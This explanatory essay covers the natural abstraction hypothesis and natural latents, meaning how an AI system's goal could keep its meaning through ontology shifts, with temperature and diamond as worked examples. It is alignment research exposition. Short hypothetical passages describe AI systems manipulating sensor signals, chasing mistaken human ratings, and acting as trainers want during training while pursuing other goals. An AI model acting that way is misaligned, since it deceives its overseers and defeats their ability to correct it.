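# Natural abstractions as stable targets for an AI system's goals

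## How a goal can lose its meaning as a system learns

Natural abstractions are compact summaries of parts of the world that many different capable learners come to use. They matter to AI safety because people must state an AI system's goal in some set of concepts, and the system's own concepts can change as it becomes more capable. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the independent researcher John Wentworth, says that such summaries exist and that they include many everyday human concepts. A goal stated in those concepts might keep its meaning while much else in the system changes.

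Suppose that engineers build a system to keep a room at a steady temperature. The system has learned classical physics, so it models the room as a collection of atoms and calculates the temperature from their motion. The engineers inspect the system and confirm beyond doubt that its goal is to keep this calculated temperature steady. Later the system learns quantum physics, and its improved model of the world has no atoms among its basic items. Nobody has changed the goal, but it now refers to things that are no longer in the system's model. De Blanc (2011), the source of the physics in this example, pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that such a system cannot plan at all until something determines what its old goal means in the new model.

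A system's *world model* is the part that represents how the world is and predicts what will happen. The model's *ontology* is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, and an *ontology shift* is a change in those concepts as the system learns, such as from solid objects to atoms. The *referent* of a concept, or of a goal stated with it, is whatever it picks out in the world. A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model does not observe directly but infers to explain its observations, such as the temperature behind a thermometer reading. Most of what people want is latent in this way. Wentworth (2021) observed in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that people care about trees, cars and other people, not quantum states.

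De Blanc rejected stating the goal in raw observations, which stay the same through any ontology shift, because a sensor signal is only a proxy for the change the builders want, and the system may learn to manipulate the signal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he writes that nobody knows a function of webcam input that picks out only worlds that are safe for the people outside the frame. So the goal has to refer to latent things, which are defined within an ontology.

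### A goal replaced and a goal reinterpreted

A system can end up pursuing something new because its goal has changed, or because the goal is the same but what it refers to has changed. Theorists have studied the first case at some length, usually writing a goal as a utility function, which assigns each state of the world a number, higher for better states. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) classifies agents by the utility function they use to judge the future. An agent that uses the function it will have in the future has a motive to give itself one that is easy to satisfy. An agent that uses its present function has no such motive, since changing the function would only make its later versions pursue other goals. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) likewise reports a proof that, under certain conditions, agents that maximise utility will not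 choose to modify their utility functions. It nevertheless argues for deliberately designing an agent that periodically redefines its utility function to keep up with changing human values.

Such a guard protects the formula but not the meaning of its terms. De Blanc gives an example of how that meaning can be lost. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four places. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. Its utility function U assigns numbers only to states of the old ontology, O₀, so de Blanc looked for a map φ from states of the new ontology, O₁, to probabilities over states of O₀. The translated goal is then U∘φ, which scores each new state by the old states it corresponds to. To choose φ, he paired it with a second map in the other direction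 and searched for the pair under which each model could best simulate the other's movements and predict the same sensor readings.

The best of ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and split the new middle place about evenly between the two old interior places. This preserved the agent's goal, with a utility of 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. The same map would have distorted a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand at the second place from the left, the translation would have assigned full utility there but also 0.503 at the new middle place, adding a preference that wasn't in the original goal. The ends can be matched reliably because they look different from everywhere else, and both models have to represent that difference. The interior places look alike, so the models' predictions provide little basis for matching new ones to old ones.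 De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, and it becomes intractable for large ontologies.

Human concepts have also gone through ontology shifts, and some kept their meaning better than others. When people put wood under a microscope and found cells, they did not conclude that the things they had called trees were really something else, an example Wentworth gives in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The concept of "fish" changed more. In an interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Daniel Filan pointed out that some biblical texts seem to count whales as fish, while modern biologists do not. Wentworth replied that the whale lies on the edge of two overlapping clusters, fish and mammals, and that descent became the more useful basis for sorting animals once biologists could read genetic code. That is a fair defence of "fish" as a concept,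 but if someone had told a system to protect all fish, the same instruction would cover different animals after the shift.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth's 2021 post divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, *abstractability*, is that for most physical systems, all the information that matters far away from the system fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system has. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. The second, *convergence*, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. The third, *human-compatibility*, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

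Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. To test them, one could simulate a realistic system in low-level detail, compute what information travels far, and check whether that information is low-dimensional and whether people recognise it. He calls convergence a more mathematical claim, ideally settled by theorems about which learners acquire which abstractions in which environments. Experiments would still be needed to show which theorems are worth proving. For instance, one could train a predictor in an environment with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the predictor.

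We have reason to expect different learners to converge on the same concepts because they need to predict much the same things. Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat has no effect on the mouse that the mouse could predict, but the cat's position and direction matter a great deal, and they would matter to many creatures with quite different aims. The argument is plausible but informal. Jenner and colleagues reviewed the mathematics then available and found no theorem that implied convergence in any form. Later work on natural latents, which bears on when one model's concepts carry over into another's, filled part of this gap. Even so, Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, considers how trained networks come to represent the structure of their environment a much more open question than what that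 structure is.

Jenner and colleagues also identified an assumption that is important for goals, that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. A learner could track a gear's speed of rotation and its temperature, or some weighted sum of the two, and varying the weights would give endlessly many slightly different concepts. If minds used that whole continuum, a goal meant to refer to one concept could end up referring to a similar one without anyone noticing. If there were only a few distinct candidates, a roughly correct specification would be enough to pick out the right one. In their review, they found no result that established discreteness.

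A weaker version of the hypothesis would still be useful. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), an overview of the subject, adopts John Maxwell's distinction between a *unique* and a *useful* abstraction hypothesis. Under the unique version, there is one definitive concept for humans and machines to find. Under the useful version, there is a manageable set of good concepts, and a system that learns widely enough will probably have ours among them. The useful version fits better with the fact that human cultures and academic fields divide the same subject matter differently, but it leaves more work to do, because someone has to find the right concept in the set.

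### Four conditions for a stable goal

Even the unique version would not by itself produce a stable goal. For shared concepts to yield a goal that keeps its meaning, the concept used to state the goal must meet four conditions.

1. *Convergence*: capable learners arrive at the concept, whatever their design. Of two otherwise identical systems, one that sees the world through a black-and-white camera may never form the concept "blue", an example from *Abstractions are not Natural*.
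2. *Translation*: the concepts of the later, more capable model suffice to compute the earlier one. A later model might hold all the information in the old concept but in a scrambled form that no feasible computation could undo.
3. *Attachment*: the system's goal fastens on that concept, and stays fastened to it, instead of to a proxy, something that goes along with the target in familiar cases without being the target. A system that learns from human ratings may come to want high ratings, including those that people give by mistake.
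4. *Robustness*: the concept still sorts cases as intended when a strong optimiser pushes the world into unfamiliar states. Ownership of land in American law once extended upward without limit, which worked well enough until there were aeroplanes.

The hypothesis is a claim about world models, so it bears directly only on convergence and translation, which are facts about world models. Its support for translation is also incomplete. The scrambling example adapts a point that Jenner and colleagues make about information theory, which Wentworth's results are stated in. A one-way permutation is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Its output contains all the information in its input, but someone who has only the output cannot use that information. Two minds could therefore share an abstraction in the information-theoretic sense and still be unable to translate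 between their versions of it.

Systems that share a concept can use it for different goals, as a doctor and a poisoner do with the concept of a lethal dose. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect that goals will not converge in the way beliefs do. A learner with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions and gets corrected, but a goal that fits the training cases and diverges from the intended goal everywhere else isn't corrected in this way. He also argues that no one knows how to use rewards and sensory inputs to make a system's goal refer to a particular latent thing in its environment.

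The hypothesis may still help indirectly with attachment. The 2021 overview argues that if the intended target is a natural abstraction, training is more likely to produce a system that aims at it, or at something basically right, than one that aims at a proxy. But this could also make deception easier, because a system that accurately understands what its trainers want is better able to behave that way during training while pursuing something else.

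Which abstractions are natural depends on the state of the world. Wentworth remarks in the comments on his 2021 post that if the Earth were destroyed and a single tree remained, most of that tree's genetic sequence would no longer predict anything far away, and so would stop being a natural abstraction. The sequence is one now because there are so many similar trees. Another commenter noted that a concept that isn't natural can also become so if sufficiently influential agents organise their behaviour around it. An AI system powerful enough to remake its surroundings would be such an agent. It could change which concepts summarise the world well, and the one in its own goal might not be among them.

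### What depends on the hypothesis

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that most of the difference between his outlook and Yudkowsky's comes from Yudkowsky rejecting natural abstraction. He then asked what he would think if he rejected it too, taking for simplicity an extreme case in which nobody can translate human concepts faithfully into an AI system's ontology. Giving the system human values would then be impossible, and so would getting it to follow instructions as people mean them, because it could not represent the meaning. Corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown, would also be impossible unless the concept were so natural that even a very alien mind would have it. Interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a network, would offer only rough correlations that break down in new situations. A system with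 the goal of keeping humans around would preserve whatever fit its own notion of "human", and might replace people with something that fit that notion but needed fewer resources.

Wentworth wrote that in such a world he would find a 99 per cent probability of doom entirely reasonable. He expects the disaster would come when a superhuman system put enough pressure on the world to make the imperfect translation fail. If natural abstraction basically works, most human concepts do translate and all of those approaches are possible again, though each would still have to be carried out. He gave Yudkowsky about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right, which is a personal estimate and not the result of a calculation.

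Wentworth took item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe, as Yudkowsky's plainest statement: "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew what GPT-3, then a well-known language model, was thinking, and that the difficulty went beyond its unreadable numbers. He thought that whatever lay behind them very likely would not translate well into human thought, even for a reader who could see it clearly. This is thin evidence, because it combines an admission of ignorance about one early model with a guess about what lay inside it, and researchers have since looked inside many networks.

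His reply under Wentworth's post makes finer distinctions than number 33. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects the match with human concepts to be worse where the ontology deals with possible actions, and worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the internals of the mind that uses them. He considers human values and corrigibility both heavily reflective. He also guesses that more of the disagreement comes from his doubt that machine learning can robustly point a system in any direction its builders choose, even when the system has a suitable concept to point at. Wentworth answered that he shares this doubt about attaching goals to concepts. Wentworth's hopes rest on other methods, such as finding the right concept inside a trained system and redirecting the system's planning toward it.

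The current dispute about natural abstraction is over how far the shared concepts extend beyond basic physical ones like electrons. A commenter on the 2021 post suggested that a human concept is more likely to be natural the more it depends on the thing it describes, rather than on the history or biology of the people describing it. By that rule, "tree" does better than "justice", since human ideas of justice probably owe a good deal to social instincts that evolution could have shaped otherwise. A reader of *The Plan* made the same complaint about "love" and "humour". The concepts that people would most like an advanced system to serve, such as wellbeing, honesty and fairness, are mostly doubtful by this rule, and success with physical concepts does not show that these are natural too. The place to begin is with a quantity like temperature, a concept that depends mostly on physics and very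 little on human nature.

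## Temperature and what the theorem guarantees

A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, and they collide chaotically. Each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so even an excellent measurement of the individual molecules soon becomes useless for prediction. Only the information in conserved quantities lasts: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the container. Wentworth argues in *The Plan* that these few numbers summarise everything that could help anyone predict the gas a short time later. He thinks the same summary would serve a human, an alien or a superintelligence, since even a superintelligence would start with some uncertainty about a real gas. For a fixed amount of gas in a fixed volume, knowing the energy is equivalent to knowing the temperature.

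Wentworth and David Lorell give this kind of argument a mathematical form in *Natural Latents* (2025). They ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts are computable from another agent's, no matter how the other agent models the world, and they answer with two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

### Mediation and redundancy

Divide the container into chunks, each far from the others but large enough to hold a great many molecules. Write X₁, X₂ and so on for the detailed states of the chunks, and Λ for a latent variable, which here is the temperature. Λ *mediates* between the chunks if they are independent for anyone who knows Λ:

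P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

When the temperature is unknown, the chunks are strongly dependent, because if the left-hand chunk is hot, the right-hand one is almost certainly hot too. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the right-hand chunk by examining the left-hand one.

Λ is *redundant* over the chunks if each chunk is enough, by itself, to reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell measure this with entropy, H, which is the amount of information a person still lacks, in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The condition is

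H(Λ | X_j) ≤ ε for every chunk j

where ε is a small error, or zero in the exact case. Temperature meets the condition because every chunk contains enough molecules for a precise estimate. A single molecule would not do, since its speed is only weak evidence of the temperature.

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. Meeting just one is easy. The complete state of the left-hand chunk, X₁, trivially mediates between the chunks, because once X₁ is known, there is nothing left to learn about it. But it isn't redundant, because nobody could recover it from the right-hand chunk. Whether the gas is warmer than 20 °C is redundant unless the temperature is extremely close to 20 °C, but it doesn't mediate, because the chunks still share the exact temperature.

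Temperature varies continuously, and no chunk reveals infinitely many digits of it, so the redundancy formula applies only to a rounded value. A few cubic centimetres of air hold about 10²⁰ molecules, enough at equilibrium to fix the temperature to within a few hundred-millionths of a degree. If two people examine different chunks and round to the nearest hundredth of a degree, they disagree only when the true value falls almost exactly on a rounding boundary. By a rough calculation, ε is about a hundred-thousandth of a bit. However, the chunks still share the digits that rounding removes, so the rounded temperature mediates less well than the exact one.

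### Why the old concept is a function of the new one

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. A variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ. A variable Λ′ is redundant over them if X₁ alone determines it and X₂ alone also determines it. When Λ is fixed, the value of Λ′ computed from X₁ must therefore be independent of the value computed from X₂. But the two values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it does not vary. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′, so Λ′ is a function of Λ.

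Real cases are approximate, so it matters that small errors in the conditions lead only to small errors in the conclusion. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* recasts the theorem in terms of information, which makes this easy to see. Let ε_med be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share for someone who knows Λ. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows only X₁ or only X₂. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ consists of whatever learning X₂ would remove and whatever would remain even then. The remainder is at most ε₂. Learning X₂ can help only so far as X₂ carries information about X₁, which is at most ε_med, or about some part of Λ′ that X₁ leaves unsettled, which is at most ε₁. So

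H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

To apply this to two minds, Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with entirely different latent variables. Each agent's latent has to mediate between X₁ and X₂, meaning that it fully explains how the two are related. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is. She has that guarantee if her latent is natural, because a natural latent is redundant and Bob's latent is a mediator.

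Alice can get this guarantee only if her latent satisfies the redundancy condition. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. For the guarantee to cover that case, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, and being a function of each is exactly the redundancy condition. For example, if Bob models a gas by memorising the full state of its left half, he can still work out the temperature, but he can't work out a concept of Alice's that depends on details found only in the right half.

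It follows that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains it, and also the largest redundant variable. If both agents use natural latents, each can compute the other's. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that these properties would lead many kinds of learner to adopt natural latents. A system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel would benefit from keeping only the smallest mediator, and one that must cope with losing any single input would benefit from relying on information recorded everywhere. They offer this as intuition, without a proof. The theorems concern translation between concepts agents already have, and the evidence that learners converge comes mostly from experiments on neural networks.

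### Rewriting a goal

To apply the theorem to a goal, we can treat Alice as the system before it learns something and Bob as the same system afterwards. If the old concept is a function f of the new one, a utility U(old) becomes U(f(new)). The system in de Blanc's example keeps a room at a steady temperature and then learns quantum physics. Suppose its utility is highest at 20 °C and falls off on either side. Its new model has no classical atoms, but if temperature is a function f of the latent that model uses, the system can use f to compute the temperature, apply its old utility and rank its options as before.

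De Blanc had to search for a map between the old and new models, but with a natural latent, in the exact case, only one function f gives the right answer for every state that is possible under the models.

The argument also works for many concepts that are not natural latents. The theorem requires the new model's latent to be a mediator, but the old concept only has to be redundant. So a goal can use the temperature rounded to a hundredth of a degree, or whether the room is warmer than 20 °C, although neither mediates between chunks of air. To check whether a goal will translate, one can therefore ask whether separate parts of the world each reveal the concept it uses.

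### What an average error can hide

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent given the bias. The first batch's median is only approximately redundant. It can be calculated from the first batch, but someone who saw only the second batch would be unsure of it if the coin were close to fair.

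That uncertainty averages 0.058 bits over all possible biases. A rough calculation gives about the same figure. A thousand flips measure the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the majority is seriously in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. Those biases make up 6 per cent of the possibilities, and the uncertainty for them is roughly one bit.

Wentworth and Lorell count the 0.058 bits once for each batch and conclude that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch completely determines its own majority, so ε₁ is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits, a refinement they leave as an exercise. Integrating directly over the possible biases gives the actual value, about 0.04 bits.

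An error of 0.12 bits is an average, so the error can be much larger in some states. A yes-or-no concept that is completely unsettled carries one bit of uncertainty. The new model could therefore settle the concept perfectly in 88 per cent of states and do no better than a coin toss in the other 12 per cent. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that low entropy may or may not imply that some definite function gives the right answer with high probability. A standard inequality in information theory settles this, because the probability that the best guess is wrong is at most half the entropy in bits, which here is 6 per cent.

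An accuracy of 94 per cent may be enough for a forecaster, but an optimiser chooses which states come about. Suppose a system has the goal of making Carol's coin favour heads and is penalised for every gram of weight it adds. It can satisfy its translated goal with the smallest penalty by stopping as soon as the coin is barely past even, which is where the concept is unsettled. A system with any such penalty to minimise tends to end up near the boundary of its concept, so the 12 per cent of states that are doubtful can make up most of the states it brings about.

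Rare states are a worse problem. For a yes-or-no concept, a state with a probability of one in a million adds at most a millionth of a bit to the average, so the translation could be entirely wrong there and the bound would hardly change. Even the exact theorem covers only states to which the models assign some probability. The guarantee is strong for the world as the system has known it, but an optimiser that can make rare states common can take the world outside those conditions, so translation can succeed even when robustness fails.

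### Noisy latents and the withdrawn proof

The theorems require the old concept to have almost no entropy given one chunk. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser definition, that of a *stochastic* natural latent, which requires one chunk to provide nearly all the information about the latent that the chunks provide together, but not to determine the latent's value. This definition is easier to satisfy in practice, and the exact temperature fits it better, but it also admits irrelevant noise. The temperature combined with a private coin toss still qualifies, though no other agent could recover the toss. In the forum edition of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell describe their earlier paper as mediocre, mainly because this problem meant that everything in it needed a caveat.

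Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a *deterministic* one, meaning a definite function of the observables, with errors not much larger. In August 2025 they published a proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, in which the errors grew at most ninefold. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they worked through the proof for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw in one step. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it. The two theorems about Alice and Bob do not depend on this result, but applying them wherever a stochastic latent exists would have relied on it.

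On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof of this result in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He produced it over about a month with the help of frontier language models, and Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, has verified it. A reader who had independently written out the conjecture for Lean confirmed that the proof covers his version too. The theorem bounds the total error of the best deterministic latent by a constant times the total error of any stochastic one, where the total is the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. Readers reduced the constant in stages from 1,771 to below 7, and the final bound also has a proof in Lean. A computer-assisted proof of an explicit example shows that the constant must be greater than 2.

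A stronger version, which requires the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a copy of it that is occasionally wrong. A stochastic latent can reveal X₁ on a random tenth of occasions and stay blank on the rest, which accounts for a tenth of the dependence between X₁ and X₂ with a small redundancy error. A deterministic latent has to reveal something on every occasion or on none, and revealing something makes the redundancy error at least ten times as large.

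Whether a constant of 7 is good enough depends on how much information the observables share. A rough calculation for Carol's coin gives the bias a redundancy error of half a bit for each batch, or one bit in total, so Lorell's theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with total errors of at most 7 bits. But her two batches share only about 3.9 bits, so a latent that never varies already has a smaller total error, and the guarantee is not useful. Two chunks of air, each with 10²⁰ molecules, share roughly 30 bits about their temperature. Losing 7 of those bits would remove about the last two of roughly nine shared decimal digits, which don't matter for heating a room.

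### Which observables, and who chooses them

Both agents have to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. This is a strong requirement, since systems often change their ontologies because their old predictions failed. In the gas example, the observables are the detailed states of the chunks. A classical model describes those states by the positions and velocities of atoms, which a quantum model replaces. To apply the theorem to de Blanc's system, one would have to pick observables that exist in both models, such as the readings of thermometers around the room, and confirm that the models agree about those, though they may disagree about other things.

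This choice affects which concept results. If a fault in a shared power supply can raise every thermometer's reading at once, the variable that accounts for their agreement will include the fault as well as the air temperature. Sometimes the agents share no suitable observables. For example, the system with a black-and-white camera in *Abstractions are not Natural* makes no predictions about colour, so the theorem guarantees nothing about "blue".

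Even with the same data, someone has to decide how to divide it. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a die of unknown bias rolled 1,000 times. One roll reveals almost nothing about the bias, but the first 500 rolls reveal a good deal, as do the last 500. The bias is therefore a poor natural latent over single rolls and a much better one over the two halves. A reader of the review by Jenner and colleagues raised a harder case, the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on a floor make three objects, but no one could discover "three" by examining the rug. Perhaps the right observables are collections of three things, but then someone has to supply the collections before the theorem can be applied.

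Jenner and colleagues had objected more generally in their review that Wentworth's definitions depend on the choice of variables. For example, suppose two chunks each give a reading equal to the temperature plus independent random noise. The temperature is approximately redundant, since either reading gives a good estimate of it. The same data can also be described by the sum of the readings and the difference between them. The sum still gives a good estimate of the temperature, but the temperature cancels out of the difference, leaving only noise. The new variables contain the same information as the original readings, but the temperature is no longer redundant over them.

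Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred way of dividing the world into variables. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to treat each patch of space and time as a variable, and it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five patches far from one another. An agent's senses won't normally mix them either. Agents can still describe the inside of each patch however they like, but this is harmless because recoding a single patch doesn't change the information in it.

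Erik Jenner was tentatively sceptical. He noted that physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre, which seems reasonable even though it involves every particle at once. He also pointed out that many small local changes of variable, made over overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to a change that mixes everything. In the same discussion, a physicist who studies how the quantum wavefunction divides into branches said that his field has the same difficulty, and that several researchers there also rely on spatial locality to choose the variables.

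Locality is a good answer for temperature. An agent with a body, or with sensors in particular places, receives separate information from separate places, so it would be odd for it to start from a description built on sums and differences of distant readings. The answer is weaker for concepts whose instances do not divide into neighbouring patches of space. For example, physics does not determine the separate parts of the world over which fairness ought to be redundant.

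In 2026 critics also disputed the gas example itself. They argued that the macroscopic description of a gas depends on *coarse-graining*, in which the observer chooses how to group detailed states into larger classes. Ludwig Boltzmann's definition of entropy counts the microscopic states compatible with what one can observe. Positions and velocities are continuous, so counting states requires dividing their range into cells, and classical physics does not fix the size of the cells. The entropy of the exact probability distribution never increases, so the familiar growth of entropy appears only after someone has chosen a coarser level of description. The critics added that temperature has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can both have a temperature. They also pointed out that the direction of entropy's increase depends on the further assumption that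 the universe began with very low entropy.

Most of this counts against entropy more than temperature. Temperature depends on how quickly entropy changes with energy (1/T = ∂S/∂E). Making the cells smaller adds the same constant to the entropy at every energy, so it doesn't change that rate or the temperature. The early state of the universe may be an extra assumption, but it is the same for every observer in that universe. For a goal, it is an advantage that photons and molecules can both have a temperature. The concept depends on what the parts of a system share, so it can outlast a change of theory about what the parts are, though f will differ from one kind of system to another.

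The objection still applies to the choice of what to track. In magnetic resonance experiments, the nuclear spins in a crystal can stay at a different temperature from the rest of the crystal for minutes. An observer whose equipment responds to spins therefore has two temperatures to track, while an observer with an ordinary thermometer has one. Wentworth's account of the gas, which predates the critics' argument, can accommodate this because both observers are describing real features of the same crystal. But the example shows that the claim "any observer would arrive at the temperature" holds only for a given set of observables and a given span of time.

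### When the shared temperature disappears

Many parts of the world have no interesting natural latent between them. In the exact case, Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that common value. The heights of two brothers fail this test. They are correlated, and the parents' genes explain much of the correlation, but nobody could determine those genes from one brother's height. So if an agent forms a concept of the family's inherited tallness from heights alone, there is no guarantee that another agent's concepts will contain it.

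A natural latent can also cease to exist. If we put an insulating partition across the container of gas and heat the left half, a chunk on the left now reveals only the temperature on the left. The pair of temperatures still mediates between the two sides, but neither side reveals the pair, so redundancy fails and there is no longer a single shared temperature. Naturality is a property of a probability distribution, and heating the left half changed the distribution.

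While the gas is uniform, the goal of keeping it at 20 °C can be translated as a target for the average temperature, the temperature on the left or the temperature beside the door, because all three are equal. Once they differ, the original goal does not determine which one to use. If the left half is at 30 °C and the right half at 10 °C, a system that uses the average has fully met its goal, even though there may be no spot in the container at 20 °C. A heater and a partition are enough to produce this state, without any superintelligence.

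The mathematician Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* is another formal approach, and it handles a divided gas better. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, says its aims are similar to those of natural latents. Where a natural latent is a single variable for a whole set of observables, a condensation is a family of latents, each labelled by the observables it contributes to. For the partitioned container, one latent would cover the chunks on the left, another those on the right, and a third, such as the weather outside, might affect them all. Each group of observables has a score, which compares the information in the group with the total information in the latents that contribute to it, and the best model keeps every score close to its minimum. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) gives the resulting agreement theorem, which states that if two models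 have perfect scores, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other together with the broader latents above it. The left-hand temperature could therefore be translated between the models once the weather was included. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case. Perfect scores are rare because they require each observation alone to determine every latent that contributes to it. With imperfect scores, information can leak into neighbouring concepts, and Eisenstat's more general theorem limits how far one has to look to recover it. *Research directions in condensation varieties of objectivity* gives an almost perfect case, in which the latents are the biases of several dice and the observables are repeated rolls, but it also says that better-developed examples would be welcome.

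If the gas stays uniform and the two models agree about every reading, there is a function f from the new concepts to the old temperature, but someone still has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must work hard to establish which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world. The function may depend on the whole new model and, like the inverse of a one-way permutation, may take too long to compute. In *The Plan*, Wentworth lists related gaps in the theory of natural latents. The theory specifies what information a mind needs to pass around but gives much less detail about how the mind represents it. It might also identify energy and volume as the right variables for a gas without providing the law that relates them.

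The theorems also contain no premise about goals. They establish that a system with a good enough new model has the information to compute the old temperature. Whether the system uses that temperature in its planning is a question of attachment.

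## Diamond and the attachment of a goal to a concept

A well-known thought experiment asks for a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that diamond is a useful target because it has a precise physical definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, so the goal avoids any dispute about what people value. Arbital still lists the problem as open, even though the program may use unlimited computing power.

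Diamond is a good candidate for a natural abstraction. All diamonds have the same crystal lattice, in which each carbon atom is at the centre of a tetrahedron formed by four others. A learner that works out the structure of one stone therefore knows the structure, density and heat conductivity of the rest. The information that a crystal is diamond is also redundant over its parts, since any fragment big enough to show the lattice is enough to identify it. The total amount of diamond in the universe isn't redundant, because no stone carries much information about how many others there are. But a system that can translate "this crystal is diamond" can check each crystal and add up the diamonds.

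Arbital's definition doesn't match the diamond lattice exactly. Each molecule of the gas neopentane has a central carbon atom bonded to four others, so a fifth of the carbon in neopentane counts as diamond. This matters little, because a system would get more carbon that counts as diamond from the same number of atoms by making crystals. Lonsdaleite, a rare mineral, is a bigger problem. Every atom inside it is bonded to four other carbon atoms, but in a hexagonal pattern, and a system that followed the definition would have no reason to prefer diamond to lonsdaleite. Arbital allows any crisp definition as long as people would recognise whatever maximises it as diamond, and lonsdaleite comes close to breaking that rule.

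### From atoms to nuclei

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* examines what happens to the goal when the theory of physics changes. In its example, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their system represents each carbon atom as a basic object of type 6, with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Its utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

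If the system can consider only universes made of classical atoms, its simplest explanation for the results of quantum experiments is that an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what appears on the system's camera. The system will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside that computer. It would behave the same way if it could consider quantum universes but gave them all the same utility. In both cases, diamonds made of protons, neutrons and electrons don't affect its utility.

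The programmers would want the system to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, along with its electrons, and that a bond is a pair of electrons shared between two atoms. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and reports no known candidate formula for it. The right answer is easy to see for actual diamonds because the old and new descriptions refer to the same stones, so almost everything carries over. Other cases are harder, since some of the things people value may turn out not to exist.

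The new physics also raises questions that the old goal left open. Carbon atoms can have different numbers of neutrons. Carbon-14, which has eight, forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but weighs about as much as ordinary nitrogen. A chemist in 1900 could identify an element by its reactions or by its atomic weight, and had no reason to think that the two tests might give different results for carbon. The old model gave no probability to an atom with carbon's chemistry and nitrogen's weight, so the translation theorem doesn't cover it.

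About 1 per cent of the carbon in an ordinary diamond is carbon-13, which has one more neutron than the usual carbon-12. If the system decided that only carbon-12 was carbon, about 5 per cent of the atoms in the stone would no longer count as diamond, because an atom counts only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon. The system would then have a reason to take diamonds apart and rebuild them from purer carbon.

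Arbital's definition of diamond accepts carbon atoms with any number of neutrons. This is the natural choice for predicting chemistry, because the number of protons largely determines how an atom bonds, but someone predicting radioactivity has to track neutrons too. Arbital compares the choice to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some components of a human mind and lack others. We could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much to care. The system could ask its programmers what they meant, but it would first have to find them in its new model. If its old definition of a programmer mentioned carbon atoms as basic objects, it would have the same problem finding them.

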